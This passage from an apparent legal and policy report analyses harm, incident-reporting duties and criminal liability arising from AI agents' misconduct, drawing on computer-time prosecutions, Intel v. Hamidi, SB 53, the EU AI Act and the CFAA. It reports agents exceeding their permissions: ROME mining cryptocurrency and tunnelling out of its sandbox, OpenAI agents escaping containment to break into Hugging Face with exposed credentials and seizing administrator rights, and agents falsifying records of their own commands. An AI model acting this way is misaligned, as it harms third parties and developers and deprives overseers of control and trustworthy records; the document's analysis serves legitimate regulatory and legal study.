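Someone could argue that by inviting the model to explore, the team unknowingly consented in advance to whatever it found, including the mining. The team gave the model GPUs, tools and permission to run code, then rewarded whatever worked. Reinforcement learning depends on letting a model try things nobody has thought of.

The scope of consent depends on why access was granted and on what the person granting it knew. A firm that gives its accountant a laptop does not, by doing so, consent to her running a poker site on it.

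The scope in ROME's case seems fairly clear. The team provided the GPUs for training. The sandbox system that *Let It Flow* describes restricts each sandbox's network access, so the team had evidently not agreed to any traffic the model might send. The team also called the behaviour unanticipated, at first suspected an attack and held an urgent meeting, which suggests it had not agreed to what the model did.

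A weaker version of the argument is that the developer knowingly accepted a risk and so has less reason to complain when it comes true. But the team says it did not foresee this risk, so it had not accepted it when the first alerts arrived. Continuing without changes after the timestamps and logs had matched might have amounted to tacit permission, but Axios reports that the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model and improved its training.

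A developer does not consent to misuse by being careless, just as users did not consent by leaving their Hugging Face credentials exposed. A developer can consent only for itself, not for a cloud company whose machines it rents or a customer whose job is in the queue.

On the unauthorised-access view, we therefore can't assume that the owner has agreed to every use of assigned compute. Permissions show agreement only when they reflect a real decision to allow that kind of use.

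### Three prosecutions over computer time

American courts faced a similar question in the 1970s and 1980s, when people used their universities' and employers' computers for their own work. Those cases, unlike ROME's, had a person to charge, so the judges could concentrate on whether the owner had lost anything the law protected.

Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, needed computer time for his dissertation. His adviser had neglected to arrange it, so Lund used other people's accounts. When an investigator confronted him, he handed over seven keys to the boxes where the computer centre left its print-outs. The centre's director put the unauthorised spending on those accounts at $5,065 and estimated that Lund might have used as much as $26,384.16 of computer time in all. A trial court convicted him of grand larceny and gave him a suspended two-year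 sentence.

In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the conviction. Larceny meant taking and carrying away "goods and chattels", and nobody can carry away computer time. The prosecution argued that Lund had at least taken the print-outs, which had cost thousands of dollars to produce. But the director had testified that they were worth no more than scrap paper, and the court refused to value them by their production cost.

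Four faculty members testified that the university would have, or probably would have, given Lund the time if he had requested it properly. The court did not base its decision on this testimony, but it is relevant to both accounts of harm. On the comparative account, the university may have lost little, because it would have given Lund the time anyway. The departments whose accounts he used were in a different position because the charges came out of their allotments, even if only as bookkeeping entries. On Feinberg's account, Lund's use of the time was still a wrong even though the university would have agreed to it, because nobody had asked.

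In *People v. Weg*, New York prosecutors charged a programmer at the city's Board of Education with theft of services for using its computer for his own benefit. Judge Juviler (1982) dismissed the case because he read the statute as protecting equipment that its owner offers for hire, and the board used its computer only internally. He reasoned that a broader reading would have made criminals of thousands of employees who used office telephones and copying machines for themselves. He thought computers might deserve special protection, but that the legislature should provide it. His reasoning would help a cloud company more than it helped the board, because a cloud company offers its computers for hire.

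The Supreme Court of Indiana came closest to the problem of ROME in *State v. McGraw* (1985). Michael McGraw, a computer operator for the city of Indianapolis, kept the records of a private sales business in his assigned part of the city computer's storage. The city paid a flat rate for the computer, which had never reached capacity and was not likely to. A jury convicted McGraw on two counts of theft.

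Theft in Indiana required an intent to deprive the owner of some of the property's value or use. The majority assumed that McGraw's use was unauthorised and that the use of a computer could count as property. It then asked, "Who was deprived of what?" The city had paid nothing extra and no other user had had to wait, so the majority found no theft. It compared McGraw to a mechanic using his employer's hammer for a personal job. At most, he had committed criminal conversion, a lesser offence that requires unauthorised control but no intent to deprive.

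Justice Pivarnik dissented. He thought that much of a computer's value is in the time people can use it, and that this time belonged to the city whether or not the city needed it. The majority's reasoning is close to the comparative account of harm, while Pivarnik cared more about the city's right to decide who used its computer.

Even on the majority's reasoning, ROME's mining would look worse than McGraw's record-keeping, because the team reports that the mining took compute away from training. The evidence against McGraw showed no such deprivation.

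The prosecutors lost all three cases because the judges read criminal statutes narrowly, so the losses don't show that computer time had no value. Legislatures could rewrite the statutes, and Virginia did so the following year, making computer time and services property (Virginia CLE, *Virginia Business Torts*, 2019). The Virginia Code's *Property capable of embezzlement* (2014) lists "Computer services" among the things a person can steal, and the section was still in the Code in February 2026. New York's computer-crime statute took effect in 1986. Indiana now has an offence of computer trespass, and Case Clips (2021), a bulletin of the state's courts, describes a ruling that the offence covers even a single computer.

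### Intel's email system

A civil court can also refuse a claim because the owner has lost nothing. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails to Intel employees over 21 months, criticising how the company treated its staff. By his organisation's count, one message went to as many as 35,000 addresses. He didn't breach any security barrier, and he removed anyone who asked from his list. He sent another round after Intel demanded that he stop.

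Intel sued Hamidi over messages he had sent to its employees, claiming trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with somebody's movable property. It dropped its claim for damages and sought only an order to make him stop. The Supreme Court of California ruled against Intel in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) because in California this tort requires an injury to the property or to the owner's legal interest in it. The messages had not damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down, and Intel had no evidence that they added to the cost of running the system. Employees had spent time reading the messages and technical staff had spent time trying to block them, but the court held that neither was an injury to the computers.

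The court distinguished Hamidi's emails from spam. Internet companies had won earlier cases by showing that bulk email filled their disks and used processing power that their subscribers needed. Mining also uses processing power, so it resembles spam if somebody else needed the capacity, but is closer to Hamidi's emails if the machines would have been idle. However, the court was ruling on electronic messages, and a judge might see running a ten-hour job on someone's processors as a more serious interference.

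The court also quoted the view, from a leading summary of American tort law, that owners have enough protection against harmless meddling because they may use reasonable force to prevent it. Access controls serve much the same purpose for a computer. An owner may lock out a user who does no damage, even if the owner could not successfully sue that user.

The justices split four to three in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi*, according to the case digest Internet Library. One dissent objected that the majority had refused to protect Intel's interest in the integrity of its system. Like Pivarnik, the dissenter thought the owner's control deserved protection even without proof of a measurable loss.

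### California's exception for employees

California's computer-crime law matches the dissenters' position. The California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024) makes it a crime to knowingly use computer services, including computer time, without permission. This offence covers use, while the federal computer-crime statute is mainly about access. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the owner lost anything.

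The size of the loss still affects the sentence. For a first offence that causes no injury and involves no more than $950 of services, the maximum is a $5,000 fine and a year in county jail. The maximum rises to a $10,000 fine and three years if the services are worth more than $950, if the offence causes an injury, or if the owner reasonably spends more than $5,000 checking whether anything has changed or gone missing.

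That last category would cover some of the work ROME's developers did after the alerts. But in Hamidi's case, the time Intel's staff spent trying to block the emails did not count as an injury. The same investigation can therefore count under one California rule but not another.

The offence does not apply to employees who use an employer's computer for purposes outside their work if they cause no injury, or if the services and supplies they use total no more than $250. Because the text joins these conditions with "or", an employee who meets either one is exempt on a literal reading. An employee who used thousands of dollars' worth of idle compute could therefore go unpunished if this caused no injury.

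"Injury" here means altering, deleting, damaging or destroying a system or its data, or denying access to legitimate users. So the statute makes unauthorised use a crime in itself, but for employees it again raises a question like the one in McGraw's case.

The exception does not protect an employee who shuts others out. Terry Childs was convicted under a neighbouring provision for disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. He argued that the legislature had not meant that provision to apply to employees. In *People v. Childs* (2013), the California Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld his four-year sentence and an order to pay more than $1.4 million in restitution.

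### Sixty-four GPUs for ten hours

ROME's developers published no figures, so the figures in this example are invented. A model in training diverts 64 GPUs to mining for 10 hours. Similar GPUs rent for $2 an hour each, so the market price of the time is 64 × 10 × $2 = $1,280.

Suppose first that the GPUs were idle and that the developer rents them for a fixed monthly fee, as Indianapolis did with its computer. The model has used $1,280 worth of computer time, but the developer has lost nothing because its bill is the same with or without the mining. Under a metered contract, the developer loses the whole $1,280 if it would otherwise have switched the GPUs off. The loss differs only because of the rental contract, since the model did the same thing in both cases.

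Now suppose the GPUs were about to start a job that a customer had paid for. If the developer can rent 64 others for ten hours and finish on time, it loses $1,280. If none are available and the contract sets a $5,000 fee for late delivery, it loses $5,000. The customer may lose more than the fee covers, for instance if it misses a product launch.

The customer's case is a problem for the unauthorised-access view because an outsider has suffered a real loss without anyone breaking into anything. Even if the developer had consented to the mining, it could not have consented on the customer's behalf. On Feinberg's account, the developer has wronged the customer by breaking a promise, and the model's lack of moral responsibility doesn't change that.

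The rules in the legal cases apply only to a person who can be charged or sued, so applying them here means imagining an employee in the model's place. In the table, this employee has no permission to mine, and the idle GPUs are on the fixed contract.

| Test | GPUs were idle | GPUs were needed for a paid job |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative account | No harm | Harm to the developer, the customer or both |
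| Feinberg's account | A wrong without a setback, so no harm | Harm |
| Theft, as in McGraw's case | No deprivation | Deprivation, though the prosecutor must also prove intent |
| Trespass to chattels, as in Hamidi's case | No impairment, so probably no claim | Impairment, so probably a claim |
| California Penal Code, section 502 | Exempt on a literal reading, because there was no injury | Probably a crime, with the higher maximum sentence |

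The last entry assumes that delaying the job counts as denying access to a legitimate user. If it does, the employee fails both conditions of the exception, since $1,280 is also more than $250. The higher maximum applies because the amount is over $950.

Pivarnik would have objected to the middle column, saying that the employee took $1,280 of the developer's property whether or not the developer had other plans for it. His argument has some merit, because spare capacity is valuable to an owner for being there when needed, and an owner who has to prove what it would have done with every idle hour will often be unable to. But the argument is about the developer's right against the employee, so it helps less when the developer's own model did the mining and there is no other person to assert the right against.

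### The engineer who deleted the data

An engineer recently prosecuted in Beijing also wanted his employer's compute, for outside jobs and for training his own models, as 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026) reports. The engineer, surnamed Wang, had joined the technology company in January 2024 to work on algorithms for AI-made short dramas. That September, he ran a deletion command on the company's servers to make room.

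The command ran for 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026). The deletion halted the company's AI development. Wang maintained that he had deleted the data by mistake, but prosecutors found chat records on his phone showing that he had done it deliberately and had long used the company's resources for private work. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan in compensation. A higher court rejected his appeal on 26 June 2026.

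Wang was convicted of destroying a computer information system, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), which cites an announcement by China's top prosecution office. His private jobs, which make the case resemble McGraw's and ROME's, were his motive. The company's loss consisted largely of the labour and compute it needed to repair the data, so compute was counted as a repair cost rather than as the value of the computing time Wang had used for himself.

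The company was harmed under both accounts, because it was worse off by the cost of the repairs and had not agreed to the deletion. Wang's case would have been much harder to decide if he had only run his private models at night on servers that nobody else was using. If ROME had erased a colleague's training data to make room for its mining, there would also be an obvious loss under the comparative account. Feinberg's account would still require a wrongdoer, and the investigator would have to look for one among the people who gave the model permission to delete.

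## Deciding whether the event counts as a reportable incident

Whether an event must be reported depends on how each reporting rule defines an incident, so some damaging events don't have to be reported, and a developer may have to report an event that injured nobody. Most definitions are based on the harm done. Some include loss of control by the developer or unauthorised access by others, usually under certain conditions.

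A company can be liable for an incident it did not have to report. California's emergency officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, and the state's attorney general sued over it three months later.

### California's four categories

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

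- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, "that results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk". This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.
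- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Unauthorised access and loss of control count as reportable incidents only if somebody is hurt. Deception is the only category that requires no harm. Legislators chose this deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they amended the bill to narrow some categories "to those that actually result in harm".

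Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The break-in clearly did not meet most items on the list. The agents caused no deaths or injuries, and the damage Hugging Face has described is far below $1 billion.

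The deception category is harder to rule out. SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to this category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing a different behaviour, whether its agents could hack the targets it had assigned. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore describes the exclusion too broadly when it says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

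An agent deceives OpenAI if it falsifies the record of its own commands, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were only small tests, so it would be hard to argue that they showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The state's conclusion is probably right, but Snow stated it at a hearing before those findings came out, and an official's remark at a hearing does not bind a court.

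A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act's annual review will do little to solve this problem, however, because it does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident would take a separate decision by the legislature.

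### New York and Illinois

The governor signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's four categories almost word for word, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not be reportable in New York either.

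Legislators in the New York State Legislature had first introduced a much broader bill. Its definition of a "safety incident" included theft of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Any of these counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt.

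The Hugging Face break-in would have had a good chance of qualifying under that wording, since OpenAI's controls failed and the agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. A theft of model weights could also have qualified, but under the final Act it is reportable only if death, injury or a catastrophe follows.

New York may still require more reporting than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. A developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

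The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four categories, and MeriTalk reports that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act looks mainly at results. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
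- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's because its property clause sets no minimum figure, while California's sets a billion-dollar minimum. Without a figure, it is also harder to tell which incidents qualify. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies.

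Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report these incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how they can comply. It gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", expressly including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights. The Code therefore directly covers unauthorised access, which the Act's definition does not mention. Because a voluntary code cannot expand a legal duty, a lawyer could still argue that the law requires a report only if a breach produces one of the Act's four results.

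OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face break-in, but commentators disagree over whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Act's text supports that warning. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and only a few ran on one that OpenAI sold to the public. If all the agents had run on the unreleased model, the same attack would have been harder to bring under the Act, though it would have done Hugging Face just as much harm.

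Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, trace such problems to the Act's design. Its drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An agent that attacks outsiders during testing does not fit those assumptions. The Act's separate obligations for high-risk systems will not solve this soon, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Many agents will also not count as high-risk.

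Smaller incidents have already raised the question of what counts as a serious incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026), Hennis concludes that the agents' use of a public German wiki was also not a serious incident.

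The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, Euronews was calling the labs' incidents the rules' first enforcement test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

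### Who must report, and when

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The frontier developer, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
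| Illinois, from January 2027 | The frontier developer, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

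In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's 72-hour limit matches New York's.

The starting point of each deadline can matter as much as its length. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If the event had qualified under every rule, and all the rules had been in force, reports would have been due by 23 July in New York, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. New York's deadline could have been earlier, because its 72 hours can begin once the developer has enough facts to form a reasonable belief, so a company can't extend that deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

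These duties fall on the developer even when an outsider caused the incident, because the developer usually has the logs and the staff who can interpret them. They do not imply that the developer is to blame. Victims, cloud companies and deployers have no duty under the three state laws unless they are frontier developers themselves. Hugging Face could have used California's reporting channel as a member of the public, but it did not have to.

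Reporting an incident to the state also does not make it public. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information each year from 2027. KQED points out that no law required developers to tell the public about escapes like OpenAI's, so nobody outside the companies knows how common they are.

### The OECD and the AI Incident Database

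Researchers and journalists often rely on two public collections that impose no deadlines or duties. Both accept a wider range of events than the laws do.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes incidents from hazards. An incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The OECD's definition of an incident resembles the EU's, except that harm to property does not have to be serious.

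The AI Incident Database uses an even lower threshold. It collects any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. *AI incident reporting*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that such a voluntary public database follows no regulatory standard and needs no input from the developer. An entry shows that somebody considered the event worth recording, and an investigator should not treat it as an official finding.

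### The OECD's entry on ROME

The OECD also runs a monitor that uses software to sort news coverage into incidents and hazards. Its entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* covers the model that mined cryptocurrency on its developer's processors. The entry lists the type of harm as "Economic/Property" and the affected party as business. A reader could easily take these labels as proof that ROME harmed a company.

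The entry also contains a machine-written explanation of why the event qualifies, but none of it is about mining. It cites a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails, outages at Amazon's cloud service, AI toys that exposed children to explicit material, and deceptive behaviour by Anthropic's Claude, and concludes that "these examples meet the criteria for AI Incidents". The most likely explanation is that the software assessed a whole article about many AI problems, in which ROME was only one example.

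The harm label may still be correct, since the losses ROME's developers reported would ordinarily count as economic harm to a business. But the entry's reasoning doesn't support the label, and the developers' paper would have given an investigator a safer basis for the same conclusion. The entry's short summary also refers to the "potential for harmful emergent behaviors", which sounds more like a hazard than an incident.

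The OECD warns on the page that its contents do not represent the organisation's official views. That warning matters for insurers and researchers who count entries in bulk. A reader can easily catch one wrong explanation, but someone who downloads a thousand labels will probably never see the explanations. Checking a random sample of the labels against the original reports would give at least a rough error rate.

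### Three events under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the ROME mining, the Hugging Face break-in, and an invented case in which an outsider copies a model's weights and nobody is injured. It leaves out questions of territory and treats New York's law as already in force.

| Definition | ROME mining | Hugging Face break-in | Theft of weights, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No: no injury, and the model was almost certainly too small | No, according to California, though the deception category leaves some room for argument | No, unless a catastrophe follows |
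| EU AI Act | Probably not: no evidence of serious harm | Disputed | Arguable, as serious harm to property |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not | Yes, as a cyberattack | Yes, the Code names it |
| OECD | Incident if lost compute counts as harm to property, otherwise perhaps a hazard | Incident | Unclear, because the AI was stolen and did not cause the harm |
| AI Incident Database | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes, if the theft implicates an AI system |

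In the hypothetical theft, an outsider deliberately takes what may be the company's most valuable property, yet neither state requires a report. These American laws are therefore far from the unauthorised-access view. They don't closely match the developer-responsibility view either, since a developer can completely lose control of its model and have nothing to report if nobody gets hurt.

### Near misses and too many reports

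Critics of injury thresholds argue that whether a failure injures anyone often depends on luck. If OpenAI's agents had got into a hospital's network instead of Hugging Face's, patients might have died, and California would have required a report. OpenAI's failure would have been the same, but a regulator told only about the fatal case would learn of the problem too late to prevent the deaths.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on reporting systems in fields such as nuclear power, civil aviation and healthcare. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and pilots use the system partly because a report can protect them from some penalties. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face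 break-in.

The usual objection to a low threshold is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Agents often misbehave in small ways. At the rate of record tampering that Wijk and colleagues found, a single test with 1,300 transcripts would yield about 90 separate events. If a developer had to report each one, an official could easily miss a serious one.

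That reply is stronger against a rule covering every business that uses AI than against SB 53, which applies to a small number of developers. A regulator could also let a developer group related events into one report, or sort them by severity. China's draft rules of December 2023 on cybersecurity incidents set four levels of severity, with a one-hour reporting deadline for the top three. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose writers include Scott Singer and Marta Ziosi, treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. It also urges the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

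OpenAI has proposed an intermediate threshold. In August 2026, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its suggested definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

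The word "could" would bring in some near misses, and the Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. ROME's mining would not qualify unless its tunnel or probing had threatened somebody else's data. The message board that OpenAI's agents built on the company's own systems in May would not qualify either, although it was an early sign of the trouble that followed. A definition limited to third parties would keep the number of reports down, but regulators would miss warnings that appear first inside the developer's own network.

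## Deciding whether the access was a crime

A break-in can be a crime even if nobody had to report it. American prosecutors would first consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute (18 U.S.C. § 1030). If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the offence would be easy to prove. But the Act requires intentional access, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter another company's systems.

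### The elements of the offence

A person commits the Act's most general offence, in subsection (a)(2), if they intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation, or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and obtain information from it by doing so.

A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. The Supreme Court reads this as covering, at a minimum, every computer that connects to the internet. A person "exceeds" authorised access by using a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information in it that they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

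Access can be a crime even if the victim loses no money. Damage and loss matter for the three offences in subsection (a)(5) and for private lawsuits. "Damage" is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. "Loss" is any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence, so Hugging Face's bill for forensic specialists would count.

The required state of mind varies between offences.

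| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the result | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intent | None required | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knowledge | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Sending damaging code, (a)(5)(A) | No access required, but the person must send the code knowingly | Intent to cause damage | 10 years |
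| Access that recklessly causes damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years |
| Access that causes damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intent | None required | 1 year |

The maximum prison terms for (a)(5)(A) and (B) apply if the offence causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year or another listed harm, such as physical injury. Otherwise, the maximum is generally one year.

The fraud offence does not apply if the fraudster obtained only the use of a computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. A person who tricked their way onto the 64 GPUs in the earlier example and mined for ten hours would have obtained $1,280 of computer time, well below the limit.

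### Misusing access one really has

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had access to a law-enforcement database that his department allowed him to search only for police work. In an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered him around $5,000 to look up a licence plate, and he ran the search with his own valid login. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

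In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in his favor. According to the opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, the Act covers people who take information from files, folders or databases that their access does not extend to, but not people with "improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them".

The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the example of a user who is allowed to open Folder Y but not Folder X. The user does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by opening Folder Y for a forbidden purpose, but may break it by opening Folder X. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared computers to land, where a person allowed in for one purpose can become a trespasser by using the entry for another.

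Under the majority's rule, most misuse of granted access falls outside the Act. Software cannot be charged, so the examples here put an employee in the model's place. An employee who used a package-installing credential to leave notes for colleagues, as OpenAI's agents did in May, would not have broken (a)(2), because they could already reach the service. An employee who mined cryptocurrency on assigned GPUs, as ROME did, would not have broken (a)(2) either, and would have gained processing time rather than information. California's broader computer-crime law might still apply.

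The same employee would be in more legal trouble for the June takeover of Artifactory, in which agents gave their credential administrator rights. Anyone who did that and then read files reserved for administrators would have gone through a closed gate. The browser that OpenAI ran with full administrator rights is harder to classify. Its gate was open, but only by mistake, so on the majority's reasoning an employee who used those rights would probably not have committed a federal crime.

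In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether authorisation depends only on technical barriers or also on contracts and policies, and the question is still unsettled. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. This would not be a crime if the employer's policy only banned using the computer for fun, but it conceivably could be if the policy banned opening the games folder at all.

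If courts accept that distinction, the wording of a model's instructions could matter. An instruction such as "Use these files only for sorting photographs" limits the purpose of access, which is irrelevant under *Van Buren*. "Never open the accounts folder" limits which files the model may open, so it might count as a closed gate even though a prompt can't enforce it.

### Entering another company's systems

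Hugging Face had given the agents no access to its internal systems, so there was no permission for them to exceed. The exposed credentials and the Modal container need closer analysis, because in both cases the agents started from something publicly available.

Reading the public dataset that held the credentials was probably lawful. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Using the credentials to log in is legally different. In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), law professor Orin Kerr argues that a person who borrows a password is authorised only while acting as the account holder's agent. OpenAI's agents were not acting for the people whose credentials they found, so Kerr's test supports marking these logins as break-ins, though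 it is a proposal rather than settled law.

The best guide for the Modal container is an older case, *United States v. Morris*. The defendant's program used an email service and a user-lookup service that were open to him. The court still found unauthorised access, because he had not used either for anything like its intended function and had found holes in them that gave him "a special and unauthorized access route into other computers". By the same reasoning, exploiting the Modal customer's application was unauthorised access, even though its endpoint was open to anyone.

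### No person chose the target

In Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Joe Patrice goes through the elements of the crime and finds nearly all of them in OpenAI's own announcement. On intent, he points out that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face. He cites a white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions, without asking whether it has a mind.

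The agents' transcripts would suit that approach. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and agents attacked Hugging Face anyway. If a human hacker had written such a note, prosecutors would have had strong evidence that the hacker knew the access was unauthorised.

Someone still has to be the defendant, because the Act applies to "whoever" commits the offence and its definition of a person includes companies but not software. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) conclude in *Operational Agency* that an AI system can carry out the prohibited act, such as accessing a protected computer, but cannot have the guilty mind the crime requires.

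OpenAI is a person under the Act, but corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. OpenAI's employees chose the benchmark, launched the agents and restarted the tests. On the public evidence, none of them chose Hugging Face or wanted the agents to attack any outsider. Prosecutors could not easily charge them as accomplices or conspirators either, because both require deliberate participation in the crime, as Just Security notes.

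The CFAA's reputation for breadth doesn't solve this problem. Prosecutors once charged the activist Aaron Swartz with 13 felony counts for bulk-downloading academic articles that, as Patrice notes, he was entitled to read. The dispute was about authorisation, not intent, because Swartz plainly meant to download the articles. Patrice thinks OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible.

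Prosecutors faced a similar gap after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. They found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and declined to charge it. Mukherjee and Chang warn that in such cases the blame may fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. At OpenAI, it might fall on the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the run did not need to stop. A prosecutor could call that advice careless, but the CFAA requires more than carelessness.

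### The Morris worm

Security technologist Bruce Schneier asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) why nobody was bringing charges against OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which he described as "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he released a worm, a self-copying program, in November 1988. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and he designed the worm to use little computing time. To keep copies from piling up, he had it check whether a machine already had one. He worried that programmers would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. It made far more copies than he expected. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical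 research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the Act. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he intended to stop people using their computers and so cause a loss. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that "intentionally" applied to the access, not the damage.

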